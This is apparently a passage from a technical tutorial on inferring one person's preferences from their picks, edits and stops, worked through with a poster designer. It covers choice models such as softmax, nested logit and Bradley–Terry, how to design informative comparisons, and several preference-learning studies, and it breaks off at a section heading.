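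A choice among three posters can reveal more about her preferences than a choice between two. Suppose she sees B alongside the original A, which is denser and higher in contrast, and a new poster C, which is less dense than B and higher in contrast, again by 0.5 each. Under the contrast hypothesis, the probabilities of picking A, B and C are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Under the sparseness hypothesis, they are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If she picks A, the probability of the contrast hypothesis rises to 82%, compared with 73% when B was the only alternative, because she has also passed over a sparse poster with equally high contrast. If she picks B or C, it falls to 39%, whichever she picks, because the odds of picking C over B are the same under both hypotheses.

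In practice we rarely have just two hypotheses, so a program searches all possible weights for those that maximize the likelihood. It usually works with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. McFadden notes that for softmax this function is strictly concave, so the search can't get stuck on a lower peak. But the function may have no peak. If the designer has picked the higher-contrast poster every time, a larger contrast weight always fits her picks a little better, and the search never ends. Schacht and colleagues keep the weights finite by subtracting a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares.

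### What picks cannot settle

Adding 10 to the utility of every poster changes no probability in the softmax formula, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Picks therefore can't determine the zero point of utility, which is the formal reason why the designer had to be asked about acceptance separately in the test of the brief. Betancourt advises choosing one option as a reference, setting its utility to zero and measuring the others from there. Each utility then measures only how much better or worse an option is than the reference.

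We also can't separate the scale of utility from the amount of noise using picks alone. If we double every weight and double the spread of the noise, the choice probabilities stay the same. When a fitted model gives one designer a contrast weight of 4 and another a weight of 2, the first may care twice as much about contrast, or she may care about it as much as the second does but choose more consistently. Betancourt recommends fixing one person's noise level at 1 and estimating everyone else's relative to it, but this still relies on other assumptions about what the people have in common. Ratios between one person's weights don't have this problem. If a designer's weights are −1 for density and 2 for contrast, one unit of contrast makes up for two units of density, whatever the noise. The inference that the engineer valued a minute of machining at between 5 and 7.5 grams concerned a ratio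 of this kind.

When the choices come from several people, the noise may reflect inconsistency within each person or differences between them. McFadden points out that a person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people who each have a fixed one. In a pooled model, twenty designers with firm but different preferences can therefore look like one indecisive designer.

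Some weights can't be estimated because the feature never varied within any set the person saw. In the formula that Schacht and colleagues use, the information a pick carries about a feature's weight is the variance of that feature among the outputs shown, counting each output in proportion to the probability that the person picks it. If all the posters in a set have the same contrast, the variance is zero, so the pick carries no information about the designer's preference for contrast. This is true even if contrast differs from one set to the next. A log with hundreds of dark posters and hundreds of light ones contains no evidence about which the designer prefers if no set included both.

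Two features that always vary together cause a similar problem. In the three comparisons that took the contrast hypothesis to 95%, the poster with more contrast was also denser by the same amount. From such comparisons we can learn only the sum of the two weights. A designer with weights (2, 0), who loves dense posters and is indifferent to contrast, would pick A with probability 0.731, just as the contrast hypothesis predicts. The 95% is therefore right only if we have already ruled out such a designer. To distinguish her from a designer who loves contrast, we would show the pair in which A is less dense and higher in contrast. She would pick A from that pair only 27% of the time, though the same pair couldn't separate the contrast hypothesis from the sparseness hypothesis. The comparisons worth showing depend on which explanations remain plausible, and there are systematic methods for selecting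 them.

A fitting program will report weights even when the picks can't determine them. With the penalty that Schacht and colleagues use, a feature that never varied within a set gets a weight of exactly zero, which is easy to mistake for indifference. When two features always vary together by the same amount, the penalty gives them equal weights. Before interpreting a weight, the builder should check how much its feature varied within the choice sets and whether it varied separately from the others.

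### Two of the three posters are nearly the same

Under softmax, the ratio of the probability of picking A to that of picking B is exp(*u*(A) − *u*(B)), whatever other options are on the screen. This property is known as Luce's axiom, or the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A builder can therefore combine picks from pairs and picks from sets of eight in a single likelihood, and calculate the probabilities for any subset of options from those for the full set.

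Softmax fails when some outputs are near-duplicates. Suppose the designer finds three posters equally good, but two are almost the same photograph and the third is an illustration. Softmax gives each a probability of one third. If she picks the illustration half the time when it is paired with either photograph, she will probably still pick it half the time from all three, because the second photograph offers her nothing new. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. In McFadden's version, people choose equally often between a pony and a bicycle. When a second bicycle that differs only in colour is added, they still choose the pony half the time and choose each bicycle a quarter of the time.

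The problem comes from the derivation of softmax, which assumed that the noise on each output was independent. Whether the designer is in the mood for photography that day affects the appeal of both photographs in the same direction, so their noise is correlated.

Fitting softmax to picks from sets with near-identical outputs distorts the learned preferences. Suppose a set contains six near-identical photographic posters and two near-identical illustrated ones, and the designer prefers photography on 60% of occasions. If all eight posters had equal utility, softmax would predict that she picks a photographic one 75% of the time, because six of the eight are photographic. She picks one only 60% of the time, so the fitted model gives photographic posters a lower utility than illustrated ones. For a single photograph next to a single illustration, the model then predicts that she will pick the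 photograph about 33% of the time, when she would actually pick it 60% of the time.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, produced this reversal in a trained reward model. They asked two language models whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4 gave more background. GPT-4 also served as a simulated judge, prompted to want either a concise or an informative answer, and it preferred the GPT-4 answers about 70% of the time. When the researchers trained a reward model on pairs with one answer of each kind, it picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each training set had one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy on the same test fell below 50%, and the model gave higher scores to the answers the judge usually liked less. The reported results cover a single question and a simulated judge, but the arithmetic doesn't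 depend on either, and it also applies to one person whose mood varies.

A generator that adapts to a person makes the problem worse because it produces more of what she likes. Xu and colleagues derive a condition for the reversal in the extreme case where people see no difference between outputs of the same kind. If 80% of a generator's posters are photographic and the designer sees eight at a time, softmax will rank photographs below illustrations unless she prefers photographs more than 76% of the time. Posters in the same style usually differ in ways that matter to her, so the distortion will be milder in practice. Softmax will still underrate her favourite style, and the error grows as the generator adapts to produce more of it.

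### Repairing the model or the menu

The usual repair is nested logit, which Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, teaches with a traveller who chooses between a car, a red bus and an otherwise identical blue bus. The builder sorts the options into groups of similar ones. The model then treats each pick as a choice of group followed by a choice within the group:

P(group *g*) = exp(*λI*(*g*)) / Σ exp(*λI*(*h*)), where *I*(*g*) = ln Σ exp(*u*(*k*)/*λ*)

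P(*y* within *g*) = exp(*u*(*y*)/*λ*) / Σ exp(*u*(*k*)/*λ*)

The sum in the first formula runs over the groups, and the other sums run over the outputs in group *g*. The number *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how different the members of a group are. When *λ* is 1, the formula reduces to softmax. When the two photographs and the illustration all have equal utility, the illustration's share is 1/(1 + 2^*λ*), which is 33% when *λ* is 1, 41% when it is 0.5, and close to 50% when it is near 0.

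Nested logit needs someone to sort the outputs into groups, which is awkward when posters resemble each other in some respects and not in others. The alternative is to let the noise be correlated, so that similar outputs share more of it. McFadden's survey describes a way to do this by letting the weights vary between occasions. Suppose the two photographs exceed the illustration by 0.5 in contrast, and the designer's contrast weight is +6 on half of all occasions and −6 on the other half. She follows softmax exactly on each occasion, and overall she picks the illustration 47% of the time. A softmax model with her average weight of zero would predict 33%.

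In 1976 McFadden considered calculating choice probabilities with normally distributed noise prohibitive for more than five options. A computer can now draw thousands of possible weights and average the softmax probabilities over them, a method called mixed logit.

Correlated noise also changes what we should infer from pairs. Suppose two posters differ by 0.2 in utility, and the noise in each is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is independent, the designer picks the better poster 56% of the time. If the posters are versions of one design and their noise has a correlation of 0.95, she picks the better one 74% of the time, because almost everything that might have distracted her is the same in both. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the second result would give a utility difference more than four times as large as fitting it to the first. If the builder mixes comparisons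 between an output and a slightly altered copy with comparisons between unrelated designs, the former will therefore look like strong preferences.

All these models need data showing which outputs substitute for one another. Betancourt stresses that picks from a single choice set can't provide this, however many there are, and that a more flexible model needs a greater variety of sets. A few dozen picks from one designer are unlikely to be enough. It is usually better to change the choice set itself, which Betancourt also suggests. A program can compare the candidates' embeddings and drop any that are too close to one already in the set. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) instead looks for a remedy in the learning method, based on a requirement from voting theory called independence of clones, which says that adding a near-copy of one candidate should not change how the others fare. Removing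 duplicates won't prevent a choice set's psychological effects, such as a poster looking better because a worse one is beside it.

### Edits and stops as choices

A designer gives other signs of her preferences besides picks. She raises the contrast of a poster, asks for another version, or stops the generator halfway. Jeon and colleagues treat such behaviour as a choice from a set of options that nobody displayed. Their formula is

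P(*c*) = exp(*β* *r*(*ψ*(*c*))) / Σ exp(*β* *r*(*ψ*(*c*′)))

Here *c* is what the person did, and the sum runs over everything she could have done. The grounding function *ψ* maps each option to the output it would lead to, *r* is that output's utility to her, and *β* measures how reliably she chooses the better option. If an option could lead to several outputs, the formula uses their average utility. When she picks from posters on a screen, each option is already an output, so *ψ* changes nothing, and with *β* at 1 the formula is softmax again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method for reading a brief as evidence is another special case, in which the options are all the briefs she might have written.

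Jeon and colleagues developed the idea for robots, but most of their cases carry over to posters:

| What the designer does | Assumed options | What each option leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a poster | The posters shown | That poster |
| Edits a poster, read as an improvement | The original and the edited version | That version |
| Edits a poster, read as a correction | Every edit she could have made | The poster after that edit |
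| Stops the generator | Stopping, or letting it finish | No poster, or the poster she saw coming |
| Gives a thumbs-down | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The poster shown, or the poster she had expected |

The last row reflects studies, cited by Jeon and colleagues, in which people rewarded and punished a learner's behaviour relative to what they expected of it. If the same holds for posters, a thumbs-down in the third month may mean only that the designer has come to expect more. Stops compare a poster with having no poster, so they provide evidence about the zero point that picks among posters cannot.

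The formula also assumes that we know which options the person considered and what she thought each would lead to. Suppose the designer edits a poster, raising the contrast by 0.5 and leaving the density alone. If we assume she compared only the new version with the old, the probability of the contrast hypothesis rises from 50% to 59%. If we assume she could have moved either feature up or down by 0.5, or left the poster as it was, it rises to 73%, because she also passed up the chance to make the poster sparser. But if her software has a contrast slider and no easy way to change the density, the right figure is 67%, and the second assumption made us too confident. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes an implied choice set, and that a wrong guess about it can lead to worse conclusions about what the person wants.

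The researchers combine several kinds of behaviour by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate *β* for each kind because people may be more careful when they edit than when they click. In their example, a simulated robot arm has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 possible weightings of these concerns. A hand-set objective, one improved motion and one comparison ruled out every weighting that would have produced the wrong motion in any of four environments. The feedback was based on weights the researchers already knew, and they treated it as error-free, so the example shows how the evidence combines but doesn't test how well the method works with feedback from real people.

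Multiplying also assumes that each action is independent of the others once we know what the person wants, which often fails in design work. If our designer picks a low-contrast poster because she plans to raise its contrast, we would count the pick as evidence against the contrast hypothesis and the edit as evidence for it. Designers in *GUIDE* picked screens with this kind of repair in mind. One possible fix is to change the grounding so that each candidate stands for the poster she could make from it in a minute or two. We would then compare the finished poster with those she could have made from the other candidates, though we would have to guess what those would have looked like.

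Jeon and colleagues suggest that a person's choice of which feedback to give is also evidence of their preferences. If a designer stops the generator instead of waiting for the poster and editing it, that suggests she thought a quick edit wouldn't fix it. This inference is sound only if she knew she could edit the poster.

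## Deciding which outputs to show and how to ask

The builder controls which posters our designer sees and how she can respond, and both limit what her answer can reveal. If she can only click on a favourite, for example, she cannot report a tie.

### What each format records

| Format | What it records | What it costs the person | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one output | A score on an absolute scale | One output to study and a standard to remember | A score of 70 may mean something else next week |
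| Picking from a pair | The better of two | Two outputs, one click | Both may be poor, and the model needs many pairs |
| Picking from *n* | One winner over *n* − 1 others | *n* outputs, one click | No order among the losers; near-duplicates distort the fit |
| Ranking | The order of all *n* | *n* outputs, several moves | Middle places may be almost random |
| Ranking with distances | The order, the gaps and a rough absolute level | *n* outputs, each to place on a scale | The scale can drift, as with ratings |
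| Accepting or rejecting | Whether an output is good enough | One output, one click | The threshold can move; no order among accepted outputs |
| Editing | The change, and what the person left alone | Minutes of work, which she may do anyway | The reason for the change stays ambiguous |

Comparisons are easier to interpret than ratings because the person has all the outputs in front of her when she judges. Asking her to accept or reject an output has the same weakness as asking for a rating, but it shows whether she finds the output acceptable, which a comparison does not. An easy compromise is to let her pick a favourite and then ask whether she would use it as it is.

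A ranking of eight posters contains 28 pairwise orderings, but these carry less information than 28 separate comparisons because a passing reaction to one poster affects all seven of its pairings. With Gumbel noise, a ranking has the same probability as seven picks in a row: the best of eight, then the best of the remaining seven, and so on down to the last two. The formula treats every pick as equally careful. If she places the middle posters carelessly, the builder can ask for only her top three and use the first three picks.

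### Six interfaces on two tasks

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and published in 2026) compared several of these formats in an experiment with 360 people. Half judged summaries of news articles, and half judged colour adjustments to photographs. After each judgement, a program chose new settings, four for the summaries or five for the photographs, and showed the results. The first four rounds used settings spread evenly over the range. After that, participants could stop when they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

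Thirty people used each of six interfaces for each task. One showed a single output with a slider, and another showed a pair and allowed ties. The other four showed several outputs at once and had participants rate each with a slider, rank them without ties, rank them with ties allowed, or rank them on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent" that allowed both ties and gaps. All six had an "I don't know" option.

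In both tasks, people who rated one output at a time needed more rounds than people who compared pairs or used several sliders. Rounds with several outputs took longer, but Ou and colleagues report that ranking took no longer per output than comparing pairs. Their statistical tests support this for summaries but show a significant difference for photographs. They report times as effect sizes instead of seconds, but they paid participants £9 an hour, or between £3 and £9 each, so the typical session must have lasted from about 20 minutes to an hour, depending on the interface and the task.

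The results on satisfaction are hard to use. For summaries, the text gives an average of 73.67 out of 100 for ranking with ties and 63.75 for pairs, but the fitted model in the results table implies the opposite order, with about 59 and 69. The text and tables also differ on whether pairs or ranking with distances led to higher learned utility for summaries. For photographs, both show that ranking with distances did best on learned utility, although it was no more satisfying than pairs. But learned utility is the optimiser's estimate, and comparing it across formats is doubtful because picks can't fix the scale of utility. Participants also felt that ranking with distances let them give clearer feedback on photographs, at about 83 out of 100 compared with 69 for pairs.

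Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances when the system can ask only a few questions, and pairs when quick decisions matter most. They advise against single ratings in any task that measures a person's opinion repeatedly. Their evidence against single ratings seems stronger than their evidence for the other recommendations. One slider and several sliders used the same optimiser, so the difference in rounds between them probably comes from the format. Pairs used a different optimiser, and the three rankings used a modified version of it, so comparisons among sliders, pairs and rankings can't separate the effect of the format from that of the optimiser. The optimiser for the rankings also learned from the order of the outputs, so it is unclear how much a model could gain from the distances.

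The summaries came from a small language model of the time, and the photographs from a conventional colour filter. A designer may find it much harder to rank eight posters that differ in a dozen ways than someone else would to rank eight tints of one photograph. The researchers also excluded people who answered very quickly, so the timings come from careful participants.

### Learning from what a person changes

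Designers often edit an output because they need the result, so edits can provide evidence without extra questions. Suppose our designer cuts a poster's headline from nine words to four. The edit shows that she wanted to change the headline. If she had instead picked between two posters that differed in twenty ways, we would have to guess which difference mattered. Even with the edit, we don't know why she shortened the headline. She may like short headlines, or the long one may have left too little room for the date.

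*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework for learning from the changes users make to a model's text. A language model writes a text, the user edits it, and the system counts the fewest word fragments someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's version into the user's. The aim is to make this number as low as possible over time.

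CIPHER uses a language model to describe in words a preference that would explain the user's edit, such as "bullet points, brief". It stores the description with an embedding of the document. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. If the user barely changes the text, CIPHER keeps the description it just used, because a new one inferred from so small an edit would suggest that the user has no preferences, when in fact the text already satisfied them. The user can also read and correct the stored descriptions.

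In the main tests, GPT-4 simulated a user whose hidden preferences depended on the kind of document. Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. A system given the hidden preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%. Learning one preference for all documents made summaries worse than not learning, because a style inferred from one kind of document was wrong for the others.

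Gao and colleagues also checked whether the inferred description was closer to the correct hidden preference than to the preferences for other kinds of document. This was true in 36% to 57% of rounds, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. The version whose emails needed the least editing scored worst on this check, so a system can save a person work without identifying what that person wants. When three people edited CIPHER's summaries, they left 60% unchanged, but they were following preferences the researchers had given them. These results don't show how well the method recovers preferences a person holds but has never stated.

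*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same edit in three ways. A model can learn to imitate the edited text, learn that the person prefers it to the original, or learn to predict how much editing a text will need. Imitation works well if the person fixes everything, but if she fixes only the worst fault, it teaches the model to reproduce the faults she left. The comparison remains valid in that case because she still prefers the edited version to the original.

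To test this, they simulated one user who corrected everything and another who applied only some of the preferences each time. The figures below are for summaries and give the amount of editing as a proportion of the text's length, so lower is better. The final test always used the thorough user.

| Training method | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
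| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preferring the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Combining the methods worked far better for summaries, but for emails the preference method alone did slightly better than the combination after thorough edits and much better after partial ones. Misra and colleagues therefore also trained several models and chose which to rely on during use by how much editing their outputs needed. They had 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails, far more than one person will produce, so working with a single designer is closer to the situation CIPHER addresses.

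Misra and colleagues show that, under an assumption about how people edit, pairs of original and edited texts follow the Bradley–Terry model, where a text has higher utility the less it is expected to be edited. A builder should still be careful about mixing these pairs with choices between unrelated posters, because an edited poster is nearly the same as the original.

Recent systems handle the ambiguity of edits in different ways. *DoubleAgents* (2025) uses a language model to classify changes to an email as style or content, and learns only from the style changes. It would learn from a user replacing "Best regards" with "Thanks", but not from a corrected date. *Promptile* (2026), which suggests reusable fragments of prompts, records separately whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises a fragment. If someone often rejects a fragment in one situation, the system ranks it lower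 only in similar situations.

*UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes only that people's interventions raise their satisfaction on average. A single follow-up may move on to the next part of the task or reflect a changed goal. The parts a person leaves alone are also ambiguous, because people tolerate faults that aren't worth the time to fix. To find out whether our designer cut the headline because she prefers short ones or because she wanted more room for the date, the builder could show her a poster with a long headline and plenty of room for the date, beside one with a short headline. Showing her another poster with a crowded headline would not separate these explanations.

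### How much a comparison can teach

We can calculate in advance how much a comparison is likely to teach us. Suppose our two hypotheses about the designer's taste in posters, that she likes high contrast or that she dislikes density, are equally likely. Our uncertainty is then one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If we show her the pair in which poster A is both denser and higher in contrast, either answer will leave us 73% sure of one hypothesis. That reduces our uncertainty to 0.84 bits, so the pair yields 0.16 bits of information. The pair in which A is less dense and higher in contrast yields nothing, because either answer leaves both hypotheses at 50%.

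In general, the expected information from a choice set is

*I* = H(Σ P(*h*) *p*ₕ) − Σ P(*h*) H(*p*ₕ)

Here P(*h*) is the current probability of hypothesis *h*, and *p*ₕ is the set of choice probabilities it predicts. H is the uncertainty of a set of probabilities, calculated as the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the options. The first term measures how unsure we are about her answer. The second measures how unsure we would still be, on average, if we knew which hypothesis was true. A good question therefore has an answer that we can't predict now but could predict confidently if we knew the true hypothesis. Picking the pair whose answer is hardest to predict is a poor substitute. Her choice between two almost identical posters is very hard to predict, but every hypothesis gives them even odds, so her answer doesn't help us tell which hypothesis is true.

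We can use the same calculation to compare formats. If she picked A from the three posters in the earlier example, that would be strong evidence for the contrast hypothesis, but we should expect her to pick it only 26% of the time. On average, a pick from the three yields 0.11 bits, less than a choice between A and B. A full ranking of the three yields 0.22 bits, but she has to study three posters instead of two, so the ranking gives about as much information per poster as the choice between A and B. Adding options to a set helps only if they separate hypotheses that are still plausible.

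A question also becomes less informative as we learn. Once the contrast hypothesis reaches 95%, the pair that began at 0.16 bits yields only 0.03. By then the builder might worry more about a rival explanation, that she loves dense posters and doesn't care about contrast. If the two explanations were equally likely, the pair that gave no information at the start would yield 0.16 bits. A program can repeat the calculation after every pick and show the highest-scoring set.

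### Designing a batch of comparisons

With many weights instead of two hypotheses, we need a measure of how precisely a batch of picks will determine them. For a pair whose features differ by *x*, the Fisher information matrix is

*p*(1 − *p*) *x* *x*ᵀ

where *p* is the probability of picking the first output and *x* *x*ᵀ is the table of products of every two feature differences. To get the information in a batch, we add up the matrices. The inverse of the total gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors. If density and contrast always differ by the same amount, the total has no inverse until the builder adds pairs in which they differ in opposite directions.

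Suppose our designer's true weights are 0 for density and 2 for contrast. We show her pairs that differ by 0.5 on both features, half in the same direction and half in opposite directions. After eight picks, the standard error of her contrast weight is about 1.6, almost as large as the weight itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes about 80 picks, or just under 40 if the differences are twice as large.

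Larger differences between outputs make a choice more informative only up to a point. If two posters differ only in contrast, we learn the most about her contrast weight when they are about 1.2 apart. At that gap, she picks the higher-contrast poster 92% of the time. With smaller gaps, noise hides her preference, and with larger ones, her answer is almost certain before we ask. But finding the best gap requires knowing the weight we are trying to estimate.

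Schacht and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the person is equally likely to pick any output in a set. For pairs, this gives the right average if positive and negative weights are equally plausible beforehand. The assumption removes the penalty for obvious answers, so their method favours options that lie far apart. An adaptive version would replace the assumption with predictions based on the picks made so far. The paper also proves that the expected error of the fitted weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the information, if the estimate is already fairly close to the truth.

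The program then has to reduce the matrix to a single number. An A-design minimises the total variance of the weights, and a D-design maximises the determinant, which shrinks the overall size of the region of plausible weights. A V-design minimises the error on particular combinations of weights. Schacht and colleagues used a V-design in their main experiments because predicting picks depends more on accurate differences in utility, such as the difference between two lighting styles, than on accurate individual weights.

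One system builds prompts for an image generator in six steps, starting with the subject and then adding words for qualities such as style, composition and lighting. At each step the person picks from four images. The number of possible combinations is enormous, so the system optimises how often each of four prompt-writing rules uses each word. In this form of the problem, any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall. With about 5,000 words, solving it takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

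Schacht and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, instructed to pick images in one of ten styles. After 300 picks from designed sets of four, the model predicted 60.4% of held-out picks, compared with 51.1% when the sets were random and 25% for guessing. The designed sets did better for seven styles, by as much as 28 percentage points for cyberpunk, and worse for three, by as much as 23 points for forests. If we treat the ten styles as a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average advantage runs from about −3 to 21 points, so the designed sets may have no average advantage.

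Each method was also tested on picks from the sets it had produced, so the two tests were different. Designed sets contain more distinct images, which may make the picks easier to predict. In a separate simulation with known weights, designed sets gave more accurate estimates of the weights than random sets. Schacht and colleagues also ran a preliminary study with a person who liked forest images, but they report only example pictures. There is good mathematical reason to design the sets, but the size of the benefit for real people is still unknown.

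### Searching for one good output

Sometimes the aim is to find one good poster quickly, and the weights matter only as a means to that. Preferential Bayesian optimisation is a method for this. It usually represents utility with a Gaussian process, which treats the utilities of any group of outputs as jointly normal and gives similar outputs strongly correlated utilities. A common formula for the correlation between outputs *y* and *z* is

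exp(−‖*φ*(*y*) − *φ*(*z*)‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ‖*φ*(*y*) − *φ*(*z*)‖ is the distance between their features and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. Unlike a weighted sum, this model can represent a taste for medium density without anyone adding a squared term. When our designer picks a poster, the estimates for similar posters change a lot and those for distant ones hardly at all. The program finds the utilities that best fit both her picks and the assumed correlations, then places a normal distribution around them. Every candidate now has an estimated utility and a standard deviation.

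An acquisition rule uses these two numbers to decide what to show next. For pairs, Ou and colleagues used a rule that maximises the expected utility of the better option. If the two estimates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the standard deviation of the difference in utility is *s*, and *d* is (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/*s*, that expected utility is

*m*₁ Φ(*d*) + *m*₂ Φ(−*d*) + *s* *f*(*d*)

where Φ is the share of the standard normal curve below a point and *f* is the curve's height there. Suppose the best poster so far has an estimated utility of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. One challenger is a close relative with an estimate of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other is an unfamiliar design with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. If their utilities are independent, the expected utility of the better poster is 1.04 with the relative and 1.20 with the unfamiliar design. The program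 shows the unfamiliar one, even though it expects her to like it less, because it has a better chance of being much better than the current favourite.

This approach suits a generator with a few settings, like the four or five that Ou and colleagues tuned. It is much harder to use with 768-dimensional embeddings like those Schacht and colleagues used, because a few dozen picks leave most of that space unexplored. It also assumes that the person's utility function stays fixed. Ou and colleagues point out that people may change their objective during the search, but the optimiser treats the resulting reversals as noise.

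The search also concentrates on posters she might like best. After 20 rounds the model may predict her preferences well among those posters but poorly among the rest, which is fine if she needs only one poster. If the model will later score thousands of new ones, experimental design is better because it also includes comparisons between posters she would never use.

### Running a session

The program should randomise each output's position on the screen and record it. If the first position adds 0.5 to a poster's utility, the designer will pick the first of two equally good posters 62% of the time. If the program always puts its predicted favourite first, this advantage will make her choices seem to confirm its predictions. Randomising spreads the advantage evenly over all kinds of poster, and recording the positions lets the builder estimate it as one more weight.

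The designer also needs separate buttons for a tie and for "I don't know". If she has to choose between two posters she likes equally, her arbitrary pick can multiply the odds of the contrast hypothesis by 2.72. In Ou and colleagues' text task, people used "I don't know" more often when they had to give a strict ranking than when ties were allowed, which suggests that some were using it to report ties. A tie is evidence that two utilities are close, and a simple way to include it in the fit is to count it as half a pick for each output. "I don't know" provides no such evidence, so the builder should leave it out of the fit but keep it in the log. Ou and colleagues' preference-based optimisers discarded both answers, so they lost the information in the ties.

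Some sets should appear twice, far enough apart that the person won't remember her first answer, and with the outputs in new positions. These repeats show how consistent her choices are, which limits how accurately any model can predict them.

The program should also draw some sets at random throughout the session. Adaptive sets depend on the model's current estimates, so if the model wrongly estimates that she dislikes illustration, the program may stop showing her any. Random sets can reveal the mistake. They also allow a fair comparison of two methods, which Schacht and colleagues' test with the simulated judge lacked. For a session of 30 sets, a reasonable starting point might be 20 adaptive, six random and four repeats.

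The session should end before she gets tired. If fatigue makes her click at random on one pick in five, the pair that gave 0.16 bits will give only about 0.10. No single number of picks will suit everyone. If her picks on repeated sets agree less often, she may be tiring, but four repeats are too few to show this within one session, so the builder should track it over several. It also makes sense to stop, even if she isn't tired, when the best remaining comparison would add very little information.

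## Fitting a model to one person's choices

A session of 30 choice sets gives the builder 30 picks, which are too few to single out one model of the designer's preferences. Suppose an embedding represents each screen by 4,096 numbers and a model gives each number a weight. With so many more weights than picks, some set of weights will almost always predict all 30 picks correctly, even if the designer clicked at random. The builder therefore has to add assumptions about which models are plausible. The common forms of single-person model differ mainly in where those assumptions come from.

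| Form | What it needs besides the picks | What fitting changes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on named features | A list of features, measured in every output | One weight per feature | A criterion is missing from the list |
| Linear score on embeddings | A neural network that produces embeddings | One weight per number, kept small by a penalty | Credit spreads over everything that differed |
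| Fine-tuned scoring network | A network that already scores outputs | Some of the network's own parameters | The network memorises the training pairs |
| Past choices in a prompt | A language model that can view the outputs | Nothing; a program selects which choices to include | The language model keeps to its default taste |
| Written profile or rules | A language model | A short text | The text gives a plausible but wrong reason |

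### Weights on named features

The builder lists features such as density and contrast, measures them in every output, and finds the weights that make the person's picks most likely. Engineers used such models for product shapes long before generative systems existed. *Learning Design Preferences through Design Feature Extraction and Weighted Ensemble* (Shin, Lee and Kang, 2024) describes a 2009 model that reduced the silhouette of an SUV to the lengths and angles of its curves and fitted a quadratic utility to each person's choices. With ten features, a weighted sum has ten weights, but adding every square and every product of two features brings the total to 65. In the earlier example with only density and contrast, a precise estimate took between 40 and 80 picks, so a builder with 30 picks can use only a few features.

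Shin and colleagues object that a few parameters can't represent a complicated shape. A criterion missing from the list also distorts the fit, as the thin wall could in the bracket example.

A weighted sum may also fit badly because it assumes that preferences are linear. A designer might want more contrast only until the text is legible. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming linear preferences can distort both how items rank and how much each criterion appears to matter relative to the others. Its alternative assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never makes an item worse. This allows for a designer who stops caring about contrast once the text is legible, but not for one who prefers medium density.

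### A linear score on embeddings

Embeddings spare the builder the work of listing features. The model is still a weighted sum with a penalty on the squared weights, here *λ*/2 times their sum. Let *x*ₜ be the embedding of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one in pair *t*, and let *p*ₜ be the probability that the fitted model gives to the choice she made. Setting the derivative of the penalised log-likelihood to zero gives

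*w* = (1/*λ*) Σ (1 − *p*ₜ) *x*ₜ

The weights are therefore a sum of the differences between what she chose and what she rejected, with the choices the model predicts least well counting most. With a strong penalty, every *p*ₜ stays near 0.5, so the weights point from the average rejected screen towards the average chosen one.

Every difference between the two screens in a pair gets some credit for the choice. The credit for a difference that varies independently in later pairs, such as the position of a photo, will tend to cancel out, but features that always occur together will keep sharing credit, as density and contrast did earlier.

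The amount of credit also depends on how strongly the network represents each property. A network trained to recognise what a picture shows may barely represent line spacing. If a change of spacing moves the embedding by 0.1 and a change of subject moves it by 1, spacing needs a weight ten times as large to have the same effect on utility, and the penalty on that weight is 100 times as large. The fitted model will then attribute her picks to subject matter wherever the data allow.

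One remedy is to allow only directions in the embedding space that mean something to people. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) finds such directions by asking a language model why someone might choose each option in many pairs, then having it condense the reasons into ten or fifteen dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. The language model compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction that best matches those comparisons. To fit one person's choices, the method uses only each option's position along these directions.

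The person can also correct the model as it learns. After each choice, the program shows what it would infer, for instance that she loves sparse layouts, and she can change "love" to "indifferent". The final fit pulls each weight towards zero and towards the value her corrections imply. If the two pulls are equally strong and her choices contain no evidence about a dimension, its weight ends up halfway between zero and that value.

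Wojtowicz and colleagues ran preregistered experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. The named directions predicted held-out choices significantly better than random directions did, so the benefit didn't come only from having fewer weights. People's corrections could improve accuracy further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles of themselves, but this is weaker evidence because people may accept any plausible description.

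The named directions captured only 14–17% of the variation among dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% among chatbot answers. The method assumes that the rest of the variation doesn't matter to the person. This assumption is reasonable with 20 choices but harder to defend with 500, when there could be enough data to detect a taste that the language model didn't propose.

### Twenty designers and their own scoring networks

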